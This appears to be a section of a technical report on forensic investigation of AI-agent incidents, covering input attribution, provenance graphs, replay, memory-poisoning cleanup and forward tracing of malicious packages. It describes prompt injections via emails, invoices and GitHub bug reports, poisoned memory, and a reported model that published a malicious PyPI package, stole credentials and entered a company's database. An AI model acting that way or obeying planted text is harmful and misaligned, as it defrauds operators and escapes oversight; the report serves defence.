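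Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. It said the interruption affected only the cost-tracking tool AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Amazon called the report of a second event "entirely false" and announced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson added that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action and that users configure what it may do.

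Amazon's and Gizmodo's accounts of the December interruption can both be right. According to Gizmodo, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", so it does not seem to deny that an agent was involved. Gizmodo grants that a person could have made the same error but objects that an agent made it this time. The role set what the agent could delete, and the model's output led it to make the deletion. In the terms used for the customer records, the operator's misconfiguration and the agent's unprompted choice may both have been causes.

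To weigh them, an investigator would need the engineer's instruction, Kiro's transcript, the role's permissions that day, and the approval settings. The investigator would also need to find out whether someone had turned off the default request for authorisation, or whether an engineer saw "delete environment" and agreed. None of this is public. Amazon knows the facts but also sells the tool, while the employees are anonymous and outsiders can't check their accounts. The two sides contradict each other on the alleged second outage, and the public evidence doesn't show which is right.

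Amazon's remedy makes sense under either account, since peer review can catch a dangerous change whether a person or an agent proposes it. But if the agent's choice contributed, correcting one role's permissions would not be enough, because the agent could do the same thing under any other role whose permissions are too broad.

### When the identity data are gone

Sometimes investigators have only the text that agents wrote, because somebody copied it into a report or an email without the logs. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes *implicit execution tracing*, which hides a statistical signature in the text while the agents write it.

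A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and usually has several plausible candidates for the next one. Each agent holds a secret key that slightly favours some candidates over others. A reader notices nothing, but an auditor who has all the keys can calculate how well each token fits each agent's key. A single token proves little, so the auditor averages over a window of w tokens:

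f(t, a) = (1/w) · [xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)]

Here xⱼ(a) measures how well token j fits agent a's key. The agent with the highest average probably wrote that stretch, and a lasting change in the size of the lead suggests that another agent took over.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Language models guessing who wrote what from the text alone reached at most about 32%. Two existing watermarking schemes, adapted to the same task, reached between 74% and 84%, so the presence of a hidden signal explains much of the method's accuracy.

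In a harder test, the researchers stripped all identifiers from the transcript of a failed task and used three diagnostic procedures to find which agent was to blame. The procedures named the right agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases with the recovered identities, and in 0% to 4.2% without them. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because without the recovered identities the procedures had no names to choose from. If a task involved four agents, a blind guess among them would be right 25% of the time. Diagnosis is unreliable even with every identifier intact, when the same procedures were right in 33% to 54% of cases.

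The method works only if every agent used its key when it wrote the text and the auditor holds a registry of those keys. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test the method against attempts to remove or forge it. It would probably help little with the invoice, since an amount and an account number leave the model almost no choice of words. It would be more likely to work on a long email from the support agent. Even then, it would identify the agent but not the person who instructed it, so it is a last resort for operators who lost their logs and does not justify keeping fewer of them.

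### Causing an effect and answering for it

Finding what caused an effect doesn't determine who is responsible for it. An agent can cause a loss, but it has no money to pay damages and can't be sued, so courts look for a person or an organisation to hold liable.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages for negligent misrepresentation. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than an action such as a payment, but an operator would still be unwise to rely on the same argument.

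The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. If the user could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other side knew or should have known this, the Model Law limits the other side's right to rely on it. A supplier who receives an agent's order for 48,000 chairs from a firm with 40 employees therefore probably couldn't insist on delivery. A model law has no force until a state enacts it, and this one does not cover leaked data or malicious code. Payment law has separate rules on who bears the loss of the 48,000 euros.

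An employee who misused the agent may have to answer to the employer, and an outsider who planted the text may be prosecuted if found. The 4,000 customers will usually turn to the retailer whichever of the four causes was responsible, but the cause still matters when the retailer decides whether anyone else should share the cost.

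## Tracing the action to the input that caused it

Before it approved the 48,000-euro payment, the accounts agent read an email from the supplier's address, the attached invoice, the purchase order, and the supplier's entry in the company's database. The email said that the supplier had changed banks and that finance had already verified the new account, though nobody in finance had done so.

Even so, the agent may have approved the payment for other reasons. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for explaining agents' actions, includes a run in which a tool's output contained an injected instruction, but the agent acted mainly because of the user's own request. Investigators have four methods for finding out which input caused an action.

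| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Following recorded dependencies | A record of where each argument came from | The chain of calls that supplied a value |
| Counterfactual replay | The stored inputs, the same model, dummy tools | How much more often the action occurs with an input than without it |
| Attention scoring | The text the agent read, its output, a model with accessible internals | A ranked list of passages |
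| Source-code backtracking | The application's code, labels from its developers | The function call that let the harmful content in |

### Following recorded dependencies backwards

A chronological log shows that the agent read both the email and the purchase order before it paid, but not which one led to the payment. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that investigators need a graph to see what depended on what. Security teams already use such graphs, called *provenance graphs*, for ordinary computers. *Minos* (2026) defines the nodes as things like processes and files, and the edges as causal dependencies, such as one process starting another. An investigator starts at the damage and follows the edges back.

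*Agent-Sentry* (2026) builds such a graph for agents and traces individual arguments. Its nodes are the user's prompt and every tool call. When a later call uses a value from an earlier one, an edge labelled with the argument connects them. For the invoice, the investigator would proceed as follows.

1. Start at the payment call and pick the suspicious argument, the account number.
2. Follow its edge to the call that supplied it, which read the invoice.
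3. Check where that call got its own argument. The invoice was an attachment, and the call that read the email supplied its identifier.
4. Continue through the inbox search that found the email to the instruction that started the run.

The edge for the amount leads to the purchase order instead, so the amount was genuine and only the account came from outside. Agent-Sentry also counts the consecutive untrusted retrievals that led to a value. The count here is three if the operator trusts neither the inbox nor its contents. When Agent-Sentry can't resolve a source, it labels it "unknown" and treats it as hostile.

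If the application recorded no sources, an investigator can search the stored inputs for a value used in the action, such as an account number. This finds values the model copied exactly, but not ones it calculated or reworded.

The graph's main weakness is that it shows where a value came from but not why the agent made the call. The claim that finance had verified the account supplied none of the call's arguments, so no edge leads to it, even though it may be why the agent skipped its check.

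### Counterfactual replay

Replay tests for influence directly. The investigator removes one input, runs the agent again and compares how often the action recurs.

1. Restore the agent's context as it was just before the payment, with the same model version and settings.
2. Replace the tools with dummies, so that no money moves.
3. Have the model write its next step 20 times, and count how often it approves the payment.
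4. Remove the email, change nothing else, and repeat.

Suppose the payment recurs in 18 of 20 reruns with the email and in 1 of 20 without it:

effect of the email = 18/20 − 1/20 = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85

The first rate matters as much as the difference between the two. If the payment had recurred in only 2 of 20 reruns with all inputs intact, the replay would not be reproducing the incident, and removing the email would reveal little.

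Twenty reruns leave some uncertainty. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 20 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.083

so the usual 95% interval is 0.85 ± 0.16, or 0.69 to 1.01. A difference above 1 is impossible, because this approximation works badly for small samples with rates close to 0 or 1. Newcombe's method, which calculates an interval for each rate and then combines them, gives 0.58 to 0.93. The email clearly mattered. With only five reruns each, 4 of 5 against 0 of 5 would give an interval of 0.19 to 0.96, which is compatible with a fairly small effect. Neither interval covers the possibility that the replay differs from what happened on Friday.

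*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which uses replay to find out why agents fail, notes that rerunning the whole task is resource-intensive and hard to interpret, because later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. It therefore holds all earlier steps fixed and changes only the model's input at one decision. But this can hide an earlier influence. If the email had already led the agent to mark the account as verified in the supplier's entry, that edit is part of the fixed history, and removing the email just before the payment will change little. The investigator should then repeat the test from the step right after the agent read the email.

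Removing an input to see whether the action still happens can also make a harmless input look like the cause of the harm. If an agent paid an invoice, removing the invoice would prevent the payment whether or not anything was wrong with the invoice. A fairer test removes only the commands from the input and keeps the facts.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether outside input caused each tool call before the call runs. It is a live defence, but investigators can use the same method. AttriGuard keeps the agent's past actions fixed and has a language model rewrite everything that came from outside. The strictest setting turns structured data into plain sentences, turns commands into reports ("release the payment" becomes "the text states that the payment should be released"), and weakens any reasons given for acting. AttriGuard then reruns the agent's model to get its next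 step. If the model no longer calls the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If it calls the tool with different arguments, a second model checks whether the original call still fits the user's task, since even harmless calls vary a little in wording.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four models on 882 attack cases from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. None of the four standard attacks succeeded, but the agents completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks and used roughly twice as many tokens. When attackers knew the defence and optimised against it, 6.6% of attacks succeeded on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for rival defences. These results are good evidence that hijacked calls tend to disappear once outside text no longer works as a command. They are weaker evidence that AttriGuard is useful for forensics, because it rewrites all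 outside content at once and so doesn't identify the responsible passage.

It may also miss the simplest form of invoice fraud. The rewriting preserves factual details, including a false account number, so the payment would probably pass the test. He and colleagues exclude cases in which the user lets outside content fully decide a critical argument, such as "pay whatever this invoice says". Tracing the account number back through the graph works better in such cases.

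*AgentSentry* (2026), a different system from Agent-Sentry, varies the user's request as well as the outside content. It replays the step with the real request and with a neutral substitute, using both the original and cleaned content for each. If the agent proposes the payment when given the neutral request and the original content, but not when the content is cleaned, the content alone was enough to cause the proposal.

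### When two inputs would each have been enough

Suppose the fraudster put the claim about finance in the email and repeated it at the bottom of the invoice. The investigator tests all four combinations of keeping or removing each copy.

| Claim present in | Payment recurs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Email and invoice | 18 of 20 | 0.90 |
| Invoice only | 18 of 20 | 0.90 |
| Email only | 17 of 20 | 0.85 |
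| Neither | 1 of 20 | 0.05 |

Removing the claim from the email alone leaves the rate at 0.90, and removing it from the invoice alone lowers the rate by 0.05, to 0.85. Removing it from both lowers the rate by 0.85, to 0.05, so someone who tested only one removal at a time would wrongly conclude that neither source mattered.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, planted the same instruction five times in long documents and scored each passage by how much its removal reduced the probability of the model's answer. Only 17% to 21% of the five highest-scoring passages contained the instruction.

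The *Shapley value* solves the problem by averaging an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. The email raises the rate by 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 when added first and by 0 when added after the invoice, so its value is 0.40. The invoice raises the rate by 0.85 when added first and by 0.05 when added after the email, so its value is 0.45. The two values add up to 0.85, the total increase from both inputs. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes a system that uses this calculation to find events that duplicate or reinforce each other. However, ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, so testing each one 20 times would take 20,480 reruns.

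A quicker approach is to remove all the suspicious passages and then put each one back on its own. In the example, the payment happens again with either passage alone. This test fails if two passages cause the action only in combination, but removing them one at a time then exposes both. An investigator who does both tests will catch most cases with two causes.

### Scoring passages by attention

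Replay is slow when an agent has read hundreds of pages. AttnTrace shortlists passages more quickly by ranking them according to the model's *attention weights*. As the model writes each token, it computes a weight for every earlier token, which determines how much that earlier token contributes to the computation.

1. Split the text the agent read into passages, for example of 100 words.
2. Feed the instruction, the passages and the agent's output into the model, and collect the weights that link the output to each input token, averaged across the whole model.
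3. Score each passage by the average of its five highest-weighted tokens, because the weights of most other tokens are largely noise.
4. Repeat this on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages.
5. Average the scores and return the five highest-scoring passages.

If e(b, p) is the score of passage p in selection b, and 0 when the selection leaves p out, the final score is

α(p) = (1/30) · [e(1, p) + e(2, p) + … + e(30, p)]

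The random selections handle cases where two passages each call for the same action. Such passages share the model's attention, so both look less important than they are. About 60% of the selections that contain one passage leave out the other, and the remaining passage then gets the attention the two would have shared.

When five copies of an instruction were planted, 96% to 99% of the passages AttnTrace returned contained it (precision), and AttnTrace found 78% to 85% of all affected passages (recall). Recall can't reach 100% when copies straddle passage boundaries, because more than five passages are then affected and AttnTrace returns only five. The search took 19 to 44 seconds. The best earlier method was almost as precise but took six to eleven minutes, so AttnTrace's main advantage for planted instructions is speed. For planted false statements, AttnTrace was also more precise, at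 89% to 96% against 78% to 89%.

Wang and colleagues then removed the flagged passages and ran the model again. Across six kinds of prompt injection, the success rate fell from 57–86% to 1–3%. This is more convincing than the ranking, because a high attention weight doesn't prove that the output would have been different without the passage. An investigator should likewise use attention to pick the passages, then replay the run without them to test their effect.

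Vendors of closed models don't expose attention weights, so AttnTrace uses a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, as a stand-in. For GPT-5's outputs, it found 92% of the affected passages, and removing what it flagged cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) also finds that signals from a small stand-in model carry over to another model's decisions. Its system, which uses gradients instead of attention, identified the right source of an agent's action in 64.5% of cases, compared with 60.4% for the best method based on a frontier model. Tracing real agents' actions is probably harder than AttnTrace's results suggest, since most of those come from questions about long documents.

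An attacker can also split an instruction into pieces. When four pieces were scattered through the text, the five passages AttnTrace returned included 77% to 87% of the pieces. Returning ten passages raised this to between 88% and 98%, but more than half of those passages were harmless.

### Backtracking through the application's source code

Developers who know which text did the damage may still not know how it got into the application. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, look for the *entry point*, which they define as the function call whose return value first brought in the malicious content. They identify it by its function name, source file and line number.

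In one example, GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that writes research reports, produced a report containing false information. An analyst could use the log to rule out invented content and manipulated web pages, so the remaining explanation was a poisoned document in the knowledge base. But the log didn't record individual function calls. The source code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in untrusted content, and the analyst could eliminate only 377 of them from the log. Checking the other 1,518 by hand would have taken hours.

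Their tool, Origin, narrows the search in five steps.

1. Developers label the functions that deal with outside sources, such as users and websites, and those that deal with internal stores, such as memory.
2. Origin follows the value returned by every call through all the variables it can reach. Programmers call this *taint analysis*.
3. It sorts functions by their role: receiving input, planning and acting, recalling stored material, or assembling the prompt.
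4. The analyst uses the log to pick a suspicious role and asks, for example, for every path from recalled material through the prompt to an action.
5. The analyst picks a likely start and end from the result. A second query returns the paths between them, and the entry point is the call at the start.

For GPT-Researcher, tracing led to the line of code that loads documents from the knowledge base. If the application logged that call's arguments, the analyst can identify the poisoned file. Otherwise, the developers at least know where to add logging.

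Cai and colleagues tried Origin on eight attack incidents in five open-source applications. Each time, the analyst ended up with one candidate, which was correct. The queries by role left between 6% and 36% of the program's variables to inspect. Three existing code-analysis tools succeeded in one of 24 attempts, even when given the correct start and end. Developers had to label only 2.4% to 8.9% of an application's functions.

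The researchers did these investigations themselves, so an outside analyst might do less well. Origin also assigned quite a few functions to the wrong role (precision and recall were between 0.70 and 0.88), but it still found the entry points.

Origin's biggest limitation is that it works only for applications with a fixed workflow, where the program's code determines what happens next. In an agent such as OpenClaw, the model chooses each step as it runs, so investigators can't tell from the code alone which tool brought in the malicious text. One of the five applications, SWE-agent, does contain a loop in which the model chooses the next step, but the entry point and the harmful effect were both outside that loop. Origin would suit the accounts agent if it always fetches an invoice, compares it and approves it, but would be much less useful for a coding agent that chooses its own tools.

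### Finding the faulty agent or step

When several agents share a task and no outsider has interfered, the investigator needs to know which agent made the mistake and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define this precisely. Let τ be a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the action of agent i at step t with a correct one, let the later steps adjust, and call the result τ′. The pair (i, t) is a *decisive error* if

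Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

The Who&When benchmark consists of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling them, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. In 2025, language models identified the right agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

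Later methods do much better. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model reconstructs which steps used the results of others, marks suspicious steps, and traces where each error came from and what it affected. It then judges which correction would have rescued the task. In one run, an agent retrieved a ranking of films at step 12, another agent overlooked one of the films at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong total. The retrieved ranking was correct, so the fault lay at step 16.

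DeFA finds the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7% of the Who&When failures, depending on the model, and the right agent in 68.5% to 72.3%. The same models found the right step in only 14.7% to 17.9% of cases when they read the whole log and gave an answer, so better models explain little of DeFA's step accuracy.

On 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, DeFA reaches 76.3% to 80.3%, but the simple approach already gets about 70%. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only those that then failed. This makes the labels more reliable than expert opinion, but one inserted error is probably easier to find than the interrelated small mistakes in a real failure.

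The definition of a decisive error is counterfactual, but the experts who labelled Who&When judged what would have happened without rerunning anything, as did DeFA. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that there is often no single correct culprit, so benchmarks that require one understate how well models perform. When errors jointly cause a failure, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. This makes scoring easier but could leave a second faulty agent unblamed.

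The failures in Who&When are also wrong answers to research questions, with no attacker involved. An investigator tracing a fraud should treat DeFA's answer as a suggestion of where to start reading, since it is within three steps of the right one about 70% of the time.

### The agent's own explanation

If asked why it approved the payment, the accounts agent might reply that the email said finance had verified the account. This explanation is easy to get and worth knowing, but it may not reflect what produced the action, and the planted text can influence it too. He et al. warn that a compromised model can produce justifications for a malicious action, so they don't use the agent's explanations as evidence.

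Wang and colleagues tested how accurately Llama-3.1-8B cites the passages behind its output. Only 21% to 25% of its citations were correct when the passages contained planted instructions, compared with 61% to 74% when they contained planted false statements. Larger models may cite more accurately, but an attacker can still tell them to cite something else. An investigator should therefore check the agent's answer by removing the input it names, such as an email, and replaying the step.

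### What weakens every method

*Lost context.* If the operator kept only a hash of the email, nobody can replay the step or score the email's passages. Compaction may also have replaced the email with a summary before the model acted, in which case a replay with the full email tests an input the model didn't have when it acted. Source-code backtracking has the same weakness if the developers have changed the program since the incident without keeping the old version.

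A newer model may not follow an injected instruction that the old one followed, so the email may still have caused the original payment even if the payment doesn't recur on the new model. The investigator should ask the vendor for access to the old version. If that isn't possible, the investigator should report the result as evidence about the new model only. The same limit applies to attention scores from a stand-in model.

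Agents behave partly at random, so a harmful action can be rare even when its cause is present. If the email leads to the payment in only 1% of runs, a set of 20 reruns will include no payment 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). The incident may have been one of those rare runs, so failing to reproduce it is weak evidence that the email was harmless.

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, so an input that poisons an agent in one session can cause harm in a later one. Suppose the accounts agent read the fraudster's email three weeks ago and saved the note "new account verified by finance". On Friday it read only the invoice and its own note. No outside input from that day contains the claim, and removing Friday's email would not change what the agent did.

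The investigator has to trace the action in two stages, first from the payment to the note and then from the note to the session that wrote it. Cai and colleagues traced both stages in Quivr, a chat assistant. They found one code path from an attacker's message to the table that stores past chats, and another from that table to the answer given to a later user. *MemAudit* (2026) handles the first stage by replay, searching the agent's memory for entries whose removal reduces the harmful behaviour. This requires the stored memory, the harmful events and a way to rerun the agent.

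A poisoned entry that an investigator finds in an agent's memory may be a copy of an earlier one. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memory, distinguishes *persistence*, when the agent retrieves the original poisoned entry, from *propagation*, when it acts on the poison and writes new entries that contain it. The investigator therefore has to check what the agent had read when it wrote the entry, and repeat this for each earlier entry until they reach text that came from outside the agent.

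## Finding how far the effects have spread and isolating them

By the time someone stops the coding agent, a build server may have compiled the malicious change, a public registry may be offering it for download, and other firms' machines may be running it. *Forward tracing* starts at the first harmful action and follows everything that used its results.

### Following the effects forwards

The investigator extends the provenance graph to records, messages, builds, packages and agents, with a link from A to B whenever B used A. Everything reachable from the harmful action is then suspect. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, write this for an agent's stored memory as

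C(F) = Reach(F; E)

where F is the set of items known to be bad, E contains the links along which one item influenced another, and C(F) is everything reachable, including F itself. They leave out links that record only similarity, because two notes about the same supplier need not have influenced each other.

Each link also needs a time. Suppose the coding agent merges the malicious code at 14:00.

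| Time | Event | What it used | Suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:40 | Build 211 | The repository before the merge | No |
| 14:20 | Build 212 | The repository after the merge | Yes |
| 14:35 | Package 5.3 goes on sale | Build 212 | Yes |
| 14:50 | Package 5.2.1 goes on sale | Build 211 | No |
| 15:10 | A customer's server installs 5.3 | Package 5.3 | Yes |
| 15:30 | A stranger signs in to that customer's database | A password from the server | Yes |
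| 16:00 | Another customer releases a product containing 5.3 | Package 5.3 | Yes |

A graph without times would wrongly mark build 211 as affected because it used the same repository, and a list of everything published after 14:00 would wrongly include package 5.2.1.

The software company can use its own logs to trace the effects only as far as the package. Registries count downloads but usually don't show the publisher who downloaded the package, so each customer has to continue the trace from its own installation. In the invoice case, most of the tracing can be done in-house. If the accounts agent saved the fraudster's bank account in the supplier's entry, every later payment to that supplier is suspect, even if the invoice is genuine.

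### Marking too much and missing links

The number of nodes the investigator marks depends on what counts as "used". *MemLineage* (2026), a design for agent memory, links every older entry in the model's context to each new entry written at that time. This is cautious, but if one poisoned note stays in the context all day, everything the agent writes that day is suspect. Summaries can also make too much material suspect. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that if a summary takes the lowest trust label of anything it covers, one untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or recording the source of each claim.

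The opposite error is to miss an effect because nobody recorded the link. A developer may have copied the malicious file into another repository by hand. Memory software can also lose links when it merges notes. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, merging kept a claim but dropped the limits on its source's authority in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. For example, "An email claims that finance verified the account" could become "finance verified the account".

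The longer a trace is, the more likely it is to have a missing link. If a log has a 90% chance of capturing each link, independently of the others, a four-link trace is complete only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Investigators should therefore also search wherever copies might be for identifying details, such as the malicious file's hash or the address it contacts.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, an auditing tool that traces outside content through tool calls and memory to a later action. On 400 scenarios, it reached a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935. At those rates, it would miss 65 of 1,000 real flows and raise about 80 false alarms. The researchers built the scenarios themselves because they knew of no existing test, so the tool could perform worse on a real company's logs.

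When hundreds of nodes are suspect, investigators have to decide which to inspect first. MemLineage gives each link a weight from 0 to 1, which can come from a second model's estimate of how strongly the older entry influenced the new one. Multiplying the weights along a path gives a rough score. A customer database at the end of two links weighted 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.45. If a breach there would cost 200,000 euros, treating the score as a probability gives an expected loss of 90,000 euros, so investigators would check the database before a test machine that is certainly affected but would cost only 5,000 euros to replace. Because the weights aren't measured probabilities, investigators can use them to order inspections but not to declare a node clean.

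As with alerts, investigators should first check the effects that will soon become irreversible. They should also check nodes with many descendants early. For example, if package 5.3 turns out to be clean, so is every installation that is suspect only because of it.

### The order of response to malicious code

1. Freeze releases, including scheduled overnight builds.
2. Revert the commit so that nobody builds from it again, and keep a copy as evidence.
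3. Withdraw the package from the registry. On some registries, marking a version as deprecated only adds a warning, and people can still download it.
4. Revoke the publishing credentials. If an outsider may hold them, do this together with the freeze, because an outsider can publish without the company's release system.
5. Rebuild from a commit known to be clean, on a new machine with empty caches, and publish the result under a higher version number so that automatic updates pick it up.
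6. Tell dependants which versions are bad, when they were available, and how to clean up. This should start as soon as the company knows the version numbers, without waiting for the rebuild.

Reverting the commit leaves copies of the malicious code running on other firms' machines, and whoever received any passwords it sent out still has them. Some firms also keep their own store of packages, which may continue to supply the bad version after the public registry has withdrawn it.

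Whoever installed the version therefore has to remove it and anything it installed, replace every password the machine could read, and check whether anyone has used them. Forward tracing then also has to start from whatever those passwords gave access to.

### Cline, February 2026

The developers of Cline, a coding agent, had to do most of this after using an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that text planted in a report could make the sorting agent run commands, and that an attacker could then reach the publishing credentials through a cache shared with the release process.

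A researcher reported the flaw on 1 January, but Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials, but it deleted the wrong token on npm, a registry for JavaScript packages. The management page showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, an outsider used that token to publish Cline 2.3.0. The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later, according to Rescana. Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the bad one at 11:30, according to the advisory on OSV, a vulnerability database. Rescana estimates that the bad version was downloaded roughly 4,000 times in those eight hours. That is consistent with the AI Incident Database's figure of about 90,000 downloads in a normal week, or about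 540 an hour. If the downloads were evenly spread, only about 120 had happened by the time StepSecurity flagged the release.

The damage was small because the added code only installed OpenClaw, which is not malicious. But updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw, so users had to uninstall it separately.

The audit Rizwan describes is a good model for forward tracing. The team started from 21 December 2025, when the flaw appeared, rather than from the first known misuse. It checked every release on four distribution channels against the source code and authorised release runs, and compared the npm packages from the original exposure window file by file. Cline's npm releases now carry a signed statement linking each version to its commit and release run, so investigators won't have to reconstruct that link next time.

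### Anthropic's package, disclosed in July 2026

The package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI spread much less, reaching 15 systems before PyPI's own security systems removed it after about an hour. The quick removal limited the spread, but the package's name was also new to the registry, so no existing software depended on it, whereas Cline had regular users whose machines fetched the latest version.

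The effects spread beyond those 15 systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), one belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package's code sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to enter more of the company's infrastructure. Anthropic reported in its September follow-up that the model had reached the company's live database. Removing the package stopped new installations but couldn't invalidate credentials that had already leaked. Mondaq notes that later agents in the UK AI Security Institute's case also reused credentials that earlier ones had left behind.

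The September account also corrected the earlier account of who was affected. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors scanning new packages in isolated environments, and that the model published three versions. The model was preparing another malicious package when its session ended. First estimates of spread often need such revision, so responders should date them and tell dependants when the estimates change.

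Anthropic informed the organisations affected by its three incidents on 27 July, three days after identifying them. By 30 July it had reached two of the three, and neither had detected the activity. A company that relies on complaints from people who installed the software may therefore wait a long time for them.

### Cleaning memory and knowledge bases

Deleting the accounts agent's saved note, "new account verified by finance", is not enough, because traces of it may remain elsewhere. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn for itself, and stores shared with other agents.

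Zhao, Dai and colleagues recommend withdrawing everything suspect before repairing any of it. Their method then rebuilds summaries and procedures from the sources that remain valid, tests them, and restores only those that pass. Six existing memory systems, which have no such procedure, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent, while the new method left none.

That zero follows from the design if the record of links is complete, so it is less impressive than it looks. If a link were missing, items derived through it would stay in use. The method also loses a lot of memory. After deletions, it restored only 22.4% of the candidates for repair in one benchmark and 5.1% in another. Even repairing every possible item would have restored only 24.6% and 5.5%.

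Many memory systems mark a contradicted fact as invalid instead of deleting it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five such systems with a revoked policy and its replacement, and tested them across nine scenarios and nine models. No system enforced the revocation by default. The revoked policy could outrank its replacement in the search results and lead agents to take the unsafe action. A filter between the memory and the agent can hold back revoked entries, but operators have to add it.

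To test a clean-up, investigators need to know whether the poison has gone, whether the useful memories survived, and whether the poison comes back. *memorywire* (2026) combines the three into one score:

recovery = harmonic mean of (share of poison removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to re-emergence

Wiping the whole store and doing nothing both score zero, because the first keeps no useful memory and the second removes no poison. If a clean-up removes 90% of the poison and keeps 80% of the useful memory, those two figures combine to 0.85. Multiplying that by a resistance of 0.75 gives a score of 0.64.

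The test used 30 planted entries. Software that looks for signs of injected commands scored 0.036, since a plausible false statement contains no such signs. Every automatic method that didn't wipe the store failed on poison embedded in an otherwise true and useful memory, such as a note with a supplier's correct delivery terms but a false account number. The tool therefore sets such entries aside for a person to review.

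A good test compares agents that saw an item and then had it deleted with agents that never saw it, as After-DeleteBench does, according to the memory survey. For the invoice, the investigator could give both kinds of agent a dummy invoice with the fraudster's account. If the cleaned agent approves it more often, the deleted item still has some effect. The investigator should also search the memory store directly, using several wordings, and repeat both checks in a later session, after the software has next merged its notes.

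Traces can persist outside the memory store too. The server that runs the model may still hold cached intermediate results from text the operator has already removed from the conversation. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit in which these cached results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache fixed all of them, so responders should start the test in a fresh session.

Complete erasure can conflict with the investigation. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) encrypts each entry with a key that depends on the keys of its sources, so destroying one entry's key also makes everything derived from that entry unreadable. This suits private data that must be erased, but investigators would lose the evidence. MemLineage instead keeps deleted entries and records each deletion as a signed event. During an investigation, responders can keep a sealed copy that no agent can read, then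 erase it later.

### Spread from agent to agent

Poisoned memory becomes more dangerous when one agent's output is another's input. *R* is the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects:

R = contacts per affected agent × share of contacts that adopt the harmful behaviour

R is 1.8 with six contacts and 30% adoption, and falls to 0.9 with three contacts at the same adoption rate. Starting from one agent, the expected numbers are as follows.

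| Generation | R = 1.8: newly affected | R = 1.8: total | R = 0.9: newly affected | R = 0.9: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0.90 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 0.81 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 11.9 | 0.73 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 22.4 | 0.66 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 18.9 | 41.3 | 0.59 | 4.7 |

Let R be the average number of other agents that each infected agent infects. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent is expected to reach at most 1 ÷ (1 − R) agents in total, including the first, which is 10 agents for R = 0.9. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until uninfected agents run short or somebody intervenes.

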